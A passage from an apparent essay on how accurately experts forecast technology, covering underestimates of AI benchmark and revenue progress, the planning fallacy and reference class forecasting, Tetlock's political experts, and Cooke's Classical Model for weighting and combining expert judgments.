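| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Most had learned of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy suggests that people who follow the field closely can avoid the usual underestimate, at least for a year ahead. Optimism alone does not explain the result, because respondents with early dates for human-level AI were no more accurate than those with later dates. Some respondents had also seen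 scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24% while the survey was open.

The revenue forecast was low partly because the organisers supplied an old starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct starting figure. The next year's forecasts were also low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

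Forecasters have been more accurate about the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and that no such effect had appeared. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, somewhat below the actual figure of 5.7%. Forecasts of real-world effects therefore do not all err in the same direction. Companies can buy AI services quickly, but the effect on national output depends on how much those services improve the buyers' own production.

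The gap between AI's performance on tests and at real work is largest for long tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on how AI performed research work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

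Naam's comparison shows a mistake in how people use the benchmark more than a mistake in the benchmark. METR states that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that success is easier to check, and that its human testers know less about the project than an employee would. Forecasters who take a 26-hour horizon to mean that AI can replace three days of an employee's work will therefore be far too optimistic. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate from models' scores on other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. In a smaller test, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance.

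### Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI?

The case that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress is that different groups have repeatedly done so. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks before 2023, as did both groups in the 2022 tournament and the expert panel in 2025 and 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites earlier cases in which benchmark progress was much faster than forecasters expected, and experts were even further off. It also describes ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best models improved only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%.

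Even people who know that forecasters have underestimated AI progress have gone on to underestimate it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. The record was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, so Cotra had already allowed for some acceleration. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, and later corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though METR might not be able to measure it.

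Forecasts may also continue to fall short because AI progress appears to be accelerating. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If progress keeps speeding up for that reason, forecasters who extend the past trend will keep underestimating it.

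The misses on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are far from independent, because better language models and more computing power contributed to all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they had been so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3%, which is the probability superforecasters gave the Olympiad result alone. For domain experts, the corresponding figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. If the outcomes were closely linked, the results are still evidence against the forecasters, but they are closer to one surprise than to four.

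The sample also covers a short period of unusually fast progress. Most of the forecasts date from 2019 or later, and the worst misses came after ChatGPT's release. A similar analysis in 1985 would have found that AI researchers such as Simon had been far too optimistic. Even recently, some people expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

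The choice of questions adds to the problem. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can score automatically, and AI developers can train their systems on similar tasks, so AI is likely to improve fastest at these tasks. Forecasting organisers ask about benchmarks because the answers will be clear. They have asked much less about whether AI can choose a good research direction or run a project over several months. On broader sets of questions, the bias weakens or reverses. Prieto found no bias across the whole Metaculus tournament, and Gilead's team found that users of four forecasting platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology.

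The recent evidence justifies distrusting a forecast that predicts benchmark progress well below the current trend, unless the forecaster can explain why the trend should slow. It does not justify moving every AI forecast earlier. Doing so would have improved the tournament forecasts about mathematics and the panel's forecasts about programming, but worsened the Metaculus forecasts about computing power.

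Other questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

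## Why are some judgments reliable and others not?

Experts have been too optimistic about pioneer plants, clinical trial schedules and the Space Shuttle, but too pessimistic about solar power, optical lithography and, in recent years, AI benchmarks. Researchers usually explain these differences by how well experts can learn from outcomes, how many parts of a system must work, whether experts consider similar past cases, what they stand to gain, and how broad their knowledge is. Each explanation has some supporting evidence, but each fits at least one case poorly.

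### Learning from outcomes

Psychologists long disagreed about how competent experts are. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) pointed out that researchers who found poor judgment had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had studied experts on stable subjects such as physics. Shanteau's review found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

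The table takes several features that Shanteau linked to good performance and applies them to unbuilt technologies.

| Feature of the task | Does judging an unbuilt technology have it? |
|---|---|
| The object stays the same | Rarely, because designers keep changing it |
| The judgment concerns things, not behaviour | Partly, since budgets and regulators matter as well as physics |
| The task repeats | Rarely |
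| Feedback is available | Late, or never if the project is cancelled |
| Experts can split the problem into parts | Often |
| Objective analysis is possible | Often for performance, seldom for dates |

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, apply much the same conditions to any expertise that comes from experience.

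Forecasts of when someone will build a machine that depends on an undiscovered method fail both conditions. No stable relationship connects today's evidence with the date of a discovery, and a forecaster may see only one or two outcomes in a career. Forecasts of how a wholly new kind of system will change society also fail both. Forecasts of a new rocket's reliability are a less extreme case, because the physics is regular but forecasters have few flights to learn from. Forecasts of next year's price for a mass-produced product come much closer to meeting both conditions.

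Skill in one task can also make experts too confident in another. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals and intelligence analysts get useful feedback on their short-term judgments, but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. An engineer who usually predicts next month's test results correctly could be overconfident about the finished product for the same reason.

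Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true. The Shuttle's managers were also misled, because each safe return made the damage to the O-rings seem acceptable.

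Simple rules tend to do better than people where cues are weak, because the rules use the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Statistical or mechanical methods beat professionals in 63 of the studies, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. This may help explain why historical rates and trend lines have so often matched or beaten specialists' forecasts about technology.

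But experts can sometimes make accurate judgments without feedback. Nobody on Compton's committee had seen an atomic bomb in 1941, yet the committee was right about the date and gave a range that included the eventual yield. It relied on calculations from tested theory, not on intuition, so it didn't need to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Feedback also doesn't always make judgments accurate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that cost forecasts for roads, railways and bridges did not become more accurate over 70 years, although planners had plenty of finished projects to learn from.

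### Many parts that must all work

If a system needs seven parts to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.9^7, or 48%. Someone who judges each part very likely to work may wrongly conclude that the whole system is too. New medicines have historically had a better than even chance at three of the four steps from phase 1 to approval, but only about 11% got through all four.

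The 48% figure applies if the parts succeed or fail independently. The table shows how it changes if they do not, with each part still having a 90% chance of success on average.

| How the seven parts are related | Chance that all work |
|---|---|
| At most one part can fail | 30% |
| Independent | 48% |
| The team is equally likely to be strong (99% per part) or weak (81%) | 58% |
| All work or all fail together | 90% |

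In the third row, early successes suggest that the team is strong, so the chance of a seventh success after six is 95%. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, then multiply those chances. If they instead multiply the chances they would have given each step at the outset, success looks too unlikely in this case.

Engineers can often try again, too. If each part allows a second, independent attempt, its chance of success rises to 99% and the whole system's to 93%. Second attempts take time and money, so having many necessary parts is a better reason to doubt a schedule or budget than to doubt that the technology will ever work. This fits Fye et al.'s finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

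Forecasts can be accurate even for technologies with many parts. Moore's forecast for 1975 was fairly accurate, although the most complex chips had tens of thousands of components. Chipmakers made the components together in one process and could discard the chips that failed.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including building cheap robots, making enough chips and avoiding delays from war and regulation. The probabilities ranged from 16% to 95%, and their product was 0.4%.

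Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They warn against ignoring other routes to the goal and against estimating a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, but argue that they did neither. Even so, disagreements about individual steps compound. Halving the chance of failure at every step would raise the overall probability of success from 0.4% to 12%. Someone who wanted a low estimate could also get one by splitting one step into several and giving each a modest chance of failure. Similarly, a safety analyst can make an accident look almost impossible by listing safeguards that must all fail and treating their failures as independent.

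Ignoring alternative routes to a goal can make forecasters far too pessimistic. If seven independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one will succeed is 52%. An expert who examines each route separately will find that it will probably fail, and may wrongly conclude that the goal cannot be reached.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their tasks will take. They attributed it to people taking an "inside view", which is a forecast based on the details of their own plan, instead of an "outside view", which is based on how similar projects turned out.

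Flyvbjerg retells a story about Kahneman, who was on a team developing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated that the team would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable projects, and the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had already known these facts but had not used them in the first estimate.

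Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The planner chooses a set of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) provides data from 2,062 projects of eight types, and the table shows four of those types. A cost figure of 1.40 means projects cost 40% more than planned on average, after adjusting for inflation.

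| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefits ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |

Suppose a planned railway is forecast to produce $1.50 in benefits for every dollar spent. Adjusting both figures by the rail averages gives benefits of about 71 cents per dollar (1.50 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40), so the railway would lose money. This correction is rough because fewer projects had data on benefits than on costs.

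In a larger set of over 22,000 projects, half came in on budget, 8% were on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). The figures come from the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier, who also runs a firm that advises on such projects.

Managers who think a project is one of a kind have little reason to look at other projects. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 computing projects to rate how unique their projects were from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger, but the ratings were not linked to delays. The researchers interpret this as evidence that seeing a project as unique leads to poor decisions. But they chose only completed projects,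 so some managers may have called a project unique to excuse an overrun they already knew about.

The main objection to reference class forecasting is that nobody agrees on the right class for a truly new technology. Flyvbjerg admits that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says it involves "both art and science". The choice can change the forecast considerably. The two estimates of the Shuttle's booster risk based on past rockets differed by a factor of nearly 30. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found that computing projects had a greater risk of cost overruns than 22 other types of project, so a planner who used bridges as the reference class for software would badly underestimate the risk of overruns.

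Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, reply that few projects are as new as they seem. They checked the 59 computing projects that managers had rated seven or higher for uniqueness and found a precedent for every one in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to installing standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites. This is good evidence about ordinary computing projects, but it doesn't show that a fusion reactor has equally close precedents.

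For newer technologies, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest splitting the project into familiar parts or using an imperfect reference class to set a minimum. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations and had no completed programme for comparison. The official used the cost risk of transport projects as a minimum, assuming that nuclear work would be riskier, and planned to adjust the estimate later. A minimum helps in deciding how much money to collect at first, but it doesn't show how far above it the true cost will be.

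NASA allowed for the unknown more crudely in the Apollo programme. Flyvbjerg recounts that its cost engineers first estimated $10 billion, then raised this to $13 billion after the agency's leadership criticised them for assuming that everything would work. The leadership then asked Congress for $20 billion, a figure based on judgment rather than the average of a reference class. Flyvbjerg credits this margin with keeping Apollo on budget.

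Specialists who knew the developers' plans predicted the timing of COVID-19 vaccines much more accurately than a forecast based only on past development times (the outside view) would have. This is a clear case against relying on the outside view alone. Details of a plan deserve extra weight if they remove a known cause of past delays, as running trial phases together did.

### Judging one's own project

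Forecasters may give low costs and early dates because they want a project to go ahead. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation when it is deliberate and optimism bias when it is not. A consultant told him that an engineer had explained low estimates by saying "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed in print about which bias mattered more, but later agreed that both occur and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

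It is hard to tell the two apart from the results, because both lead to low cost estimates and high benefit estimates. Selection can produce the same pattern even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose two projects will each cost $100 million, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. A funder who always picks the project with the lower estimate will pick one estimated at $80 million three-quarters of the time. The average winning estimate is therefore $90 million, so funded projects will cost $10 million more than estimated on average.

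Some evidence from clinical trials suggests that experts are more optimistic about their own projects. Investigators overestimated the chance that their own trials would succeed, while cancer specialists judging other people's trials did not. The two groups judged different trials, however, which could also explain the difference.

A study of the prediction market Manifold suggests that outsiders can also be too optimistic about someone else's plan. Manifold's users trade with play money, and some of them open markets about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed 6,150 of these markets in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026). Final prices implied that 49.4% of the outcomes would happen, but only 45.0% did, an overestimate of 4.4 percentage points. The overestimate was 0.9 points in markets that other users opened about outside events. The difference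 between the two groups fell to 2.2 points among markets with the same price and similar size, duration and date.

The overestimate appeared even when the person with the goal never traded, so that person's self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. It did not appear in markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill. Other traders may have shared the person's hopes or taken the goal itself as evidence that the person would achieve it, but the study can't show which.

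Trades by people with goals also supplied 38% of the price movement towards the true outcome, compared with 9% from the creators of markets about outside events. If developers of new technologies are similar, leaving them off an expert panel would remove a source of bias but also some of the best information. However, finishing a thesis is very different from building a reactor, and the traders might have been more careful with real money.

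Self-interest does not explain the forecasts for wind power. It would presumably lead wind specialists to promote the technology, but the costs they forecast were too high. Fear of sounding foolish might explain their caution, but self-interest can explain an error in either direction if the motive is chosen only after the error is known.

### Specialists and base rates

A specialist may understand how a device works without knowing how often similar devices have succeeded. The best-known evidence on specialists is Tetlock's early work on political experts, summarised in *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities for three possible outcomes of political and economic events, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The experts averaged 12 years' experience, and most had doctorates. Their forecasts were barely more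 accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, though they were more accurate than undergraduates' forecasts. The experts were no more accurate in their own specialism than outside it.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many smaller ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, partly because they changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs only 19%. For example, if the evidence justified a fall from 80% to 60%, a typical fox would go down to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%.

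Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts did poorly because long-term political history is too complex for anyone to forecast. That is probably much of the reason, but if nothing had been predictable, foxes would have had no advantage in telling which events would happen.

Tetlock's results on political forecasting are a poor reason to distrust an engineer's calculation of stress in a beam, because physical laws are stable and engineers can test components. His results are more relevant to judgments about costs, dates and adoption, which depend on governments, competitors and customers. In the 2015 wind survey, for example, experts with broader knowledge predicted onshore costs more accurately than component specialists did.

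In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI, which is some evidence in favour of specialists. But the experts were less accurate about climate technology, so they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general, and optimism happened to be right for AI.

### Which explanations predict the direction of error?

Poor feedback and narrow knowledge predict larger errors, but not whether experts will be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The other three explanations predict that forecasters will be too optimistic when they overlook how many parts must work, take the inside view or want a project approved. The table compares that prediction with cases from several fields.

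| Forecast | Actual error | What success required |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pioneer plants | Too optimistic | One plan going well |
| Finishing one's own trial on time | Too optimistic | One plan going well |
| Shuttle safety, according to managers | Too optimistic | One design working every time |
| Limits of optical lithography | Too pessimistic | Enough improvements from many companies |
| Date of the first COVID-19 vaccine | Too pessimistic | Any one of many candidates |
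| Date of commercial fusion power | Too optimistic | Any one of several designs |

The prediction holds for the three forecasts about a single plan or design. It fails for lithography and vaccines, where many teams were working and not all of them had to succeed. Pessimism is easier to understand in those two cases, because experts can be right that each approach will probably fail and still underestimate the chance that at least one will work.

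Many teams are pursuing different fusion designs, but one unsolved problem can delay them all because every design must keep extremely hot fuel confined and produce more energy than the plant uses. A forecaster needs to consider whether the alternative approaches share an obstacle, as well as how many there are. This pattern comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it still needs to be tested on forecasts made in advance.

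Knowing the direction of an error does not always help much. Chen and colleagues found that correcting Manifold prices for past optimism improved the Brier score of later forecasts about personal goals by only 1.5%, which could be due to chance. Those prices were inaccurate mainly because they did not distinguish well between goals that people would achieve and goals they would not. Clinical investigators' forecasts of finishing on time, however, were wrong mostly because of optimism, and using the historical rate instead would have removed most of the error.

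## Does a better way of asking experts make them more accurate?

Structured ways of questioning experts can reduce overconfidence, and combining several experts' answers usually gives a better estimate than relying on one. But researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions whose answers were already known or soon would be. There is much less evidence that they improve forecasts of unbuilt technologies.

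### Cooke's Classical Model

The method with the most test data is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

The analyst asks each expert two kinds of question. Target questions concern the unknown quantities that matter for the decision. Test questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon. For example, one American public health study asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

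Experts answer each question with three values. They should think that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values create four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall in the bands in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst finds the actual proportions, *s*, and measures how far they are from *p*:

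*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The expert's score for statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. With *N* test questions, it is calculated as the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × *I*. The chi-squared distribution describes how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. The table shows some possible results for 20 questions.

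| True answers in each band | 2*N* × *I* | Accuracy score | The expert's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | 4.0 | 0.27 | Ranges slightly too narrow |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 | Ranges too narrow |
| 1, 2, 16, 1 | 12.4 | 0.006 | Middle values usually too low |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30.0 | 0.000001 | Ranges far too narrow |

The 90% ranges given by the expert in the fourth row contain 18 of the 20 true values, which is exactly 90%, but the expert still scores badly for underestimating most of the answers.

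Many studies use only about ten test questions, to avoid overburdening the experts. With ten questions, even the best possible result (1, 4, 4, 1) scores only 0.83. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that so few questions can reveal only large differences between experts.

The second score, informativeness, measures how tightly an expert concentrates probability, compared with spreading it evenly over the whole plausible range. If that range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

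Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness. If the expert with the wider ranges has an accuracy score of 1 and the other has 0.27, the products are 0.55 and 0.31, so their weights are 64% and 36%. Accuracy usually affects the weights more, because accuracy scores can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness scores typically vary by less than a factor of three. An expert therefore can't make up for very poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

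The analyst also sets a minimum accuracy score, often 0.05 or 0.01, and gives no weight to experts below it. The analyst can instead choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Finally, the analyst combines the experts' whole probability distributions rather than averaging individual values, such as the endpoints of their ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Combining the distributions keeps both ranges and shows that the experts disagree.

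### Do the weights help?

Most experts do badly on the test questions by one standard measure of accuracy, but not by two others that are less sensitive to overconfidence. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) report that 27% of 530 experts in 49 studies scored above 0.05 on the first measure, while 58% and 62% did on the other two.

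Analysts can rarely check experts' answers to the target questions, so they evaluate the method by cross-validation, calculating weights from some of the test questions and trying them on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for the same 49 studies, using about 80% of the test questions in each study to calculate the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45.

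Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in five million tries. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while the average accuracy score fell from 0.54 with equal weights to 0.43 with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss for a large gain in informativeness. Someone choosing a research budget may agree, but a safety official who fears missing an extreme outcome might prefer the wider ranges.

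Equal weighting also removes much of the overconfidence of individual experts. Cooke lists results for 58 studies, including the original 49, using all the test questions both to set the weights and to evaluate them. Equally weighted combinations scored below 0.05 for accuracy in only three studies, the same number as performance-weighted ones. Most individual experts failed this standard, but almost all panels passed it once the analyst had combined their members' distributions with either weighting.

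The results for single best estimates are similar. The usual practice is to average the experts' middle values. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from doing this was 1.46 times the error from combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result, and 1.65 times the error from doing the same with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe these as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but the ratios imply reductions of about 32% and 39%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions, which requires no test questions when the weights are equal.

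The salmonella question shows why this helps. A few very high answers pulled the average of 48 experts' middle values up to 533, but the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true value of 200.

Some critics suspect that differences in experts' accuracy are mostly due to luck, such as who was tired or which questions came up. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. The team estimates that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

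Even when experts really do differ in accuracy, the weights they receive may depend heavily on which test questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and seven of those eight had no weight in one trial and all of it in another. The evidence therefore supports the general method of weighting experts by their test results more strongly than it supports any one panel's weights.

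Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Hanea and colleagues agree that weighting experts by performance usually gives better calibrated and more informative results than weighting them equally, but note that equal weighting often does quite well compared with more complex methods. They advise against weighting experts by reputation, citations or self-assessed skill. Research has found no correlation between experts' credentials and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts.

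### Known facts and unbuilt systems

The main weakness of the Classical Model is that experts who do well on test questions about known facts may not forecast unbuilt systems well. A nuclear engineer may be well calibrated about the costs of past reactors. But to forecast the cost of a new design, the engineer must also judge how suppliers, regulators and builders will deal with problems that nobody has met yet. The shuffling experiment doesn't show whether skill at the first task helps with the second, because it compares experts only on test questions.

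The accuracy formula also treats the questions as independent. That may be reasonable for 20 unrelated facts, but technology forecasts often share a cause of error, such as an unforeseen government policy. The formula would then count one shared mistake as several separate failures.

Hanea and colleagues say that test questions should resemble the target questions and require the same kind of thinking. Ideally, the answers would come from experiments or data that become available shortly after the experts respond. For instance, a panel forecasting battery costs in 2040 could also forecast next year's costs. This would test forecasting rather than knowledge of the past, although someone good at one-year forecasts could still be poor at longer ones.

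Test questions are useful even if the analyst weights every expert equally. Without them, the analyst usually can't compare different ways of combining the experts' answers or tell whether the whole panel is overconfident.

### Discussion between experts

In the Classical Model, experts do not revise their answers after hearing from one another. Two other established methods, the IDEA and SHELF protocols, include a discussion. In IDEA, experts answer privately, discuss their reasons and answer privately again, and the analyst combines the second answers. In SHELF, a facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution after the discussion.

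Hanea and colleagues report that discussion in IDEA can improve individual judgments and usually improves the group's. Experts tend to stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. In a small study of SHELF, the group's agreed judgment was better than the initial estimate of any of its three members. Discussion can also reveal that experts have interpreted a question differently, in time to rewrite it. But discussion also makes their answers less independent. Nobody has compared the three methods in an experiment large enough to show which is best.

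### Interviews and choice of experts

How researchers conduct an elicitation also affects how confident experts seem. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) combined data from 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. It measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by the median. For example, if an expert's median estimate for the cost of electricity is 6 cents, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 4 and 9 cents, the uncertainty is (9 − 4)/6, or 0.83.

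Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than experts who answered online or by post did, after allowing for differences in technology, background and research funding. The online and postal surveys also included warnings, examples and interactive graphs meant to reduce overconfidence. An interviewer may be better at getting people to consider unlikely outcomes, or people who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded.

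The wider ranges came from lower best-case costs, not higher worst-case costs. Nemet and colleagues infer that interviews prompted experts to think of technological possibilities more than obstacles. Thinking of more possibilities would have helped with solar and wind power but not with pioneer process plants, so interviewers may need to ask separately about what could go wrong.

The choice of experts had smaller effects. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of experts in industry, mainly because of the nuclear specialists. Europeans' ranges were about 12% narrower than Americans', mainly because of the biofuel specialists. Nemet and colleagues recommend a mixed panel rather than one filled with American academics to get wider ranges, because different kinds of experts may know different things and it is hard to tell in advance when this will matter.

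When told to assume more government spending on research, experts expected a lower best-case cost but did not generally become more certain about the eventual cost.

The study measured confidence, not accuracy, because the 2030 costs were not yet known. Wider ranges are probably an improvement for people who are usually overconfident, but only the actual costs can show whether the ranges are wide enough or extend in the right direction.

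### Adding specialists in policy and markets

A team that includes Granger Morgan has proposed making forecasts over repeated rounds, with contributions from both technical specialists and people who understand technology adoption and public policy. For a new reactor, engineers might estimate construction costs for a standard design, and policy specialists might then point out that regulators in different countries will demand changes. The engineers could then revise their estimate.

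The idea addresses a cause of past errors. Engineers who considered only the equipment would have missed that many carbon capture projects had doubtful revenues and that auctions affected wind power prices.

So far, only a pilot study has tested the idea, and it covered just one part. Forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. As with the interviews, wider ranges are a promising sign but do not show that the forecasts were more accurate. The full method would also cost more, since it needs two groups of experts and several rounds.

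### Calibration training

In calibration training, people answer many questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and then see how often they were right. Someone who is right only 65% of the time when feeling 80% confident can learn to say 65% instead. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a training webinar in which two newcomers were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions but perfectly calibrated on the last. The anecdote is encouraging, but a perfect result on one set of questions may be partly luck.

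Training of this kind improves calibration but not necessarily discrimination. If events that a forecaster gave an 80% chance happened 65% of the time, changing those forecasts to 65% would improve their Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.23, but it would not help the forecaster tell which of the events would happen.

There is little evidence that training helps professionals. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training and feedback improve judgments in structured elicitations, apart from some work on undergraduates. Practising on five completed trials made no detectable difference to cancer specialists' later forecasts. Five trials may have been too few to learn from. People in calibration training can answer hundreds of general-knowledge questions in a few hours, but forecasters of unbuilt technologies seldom get so much practice.

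### Combining forecasts

Averaging several people's probabilities has a mathematical advantage. For any event:

average of the individual squared errors = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

An average forecast never has a worse Brier score (mean squared error) than the individual forecasts have on average, and the benefit increases with the experts' disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a prototype a 90% chance of working, another gives it 50%, and it fails. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.49. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the prototype had worked.

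The formula guarantees that the average is more accurate than a typical member, but not necessarily the best one. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, median forecasts were much more accurate than typical individual forecasts, but both groups' medians were far too low on several AI benchmarks.

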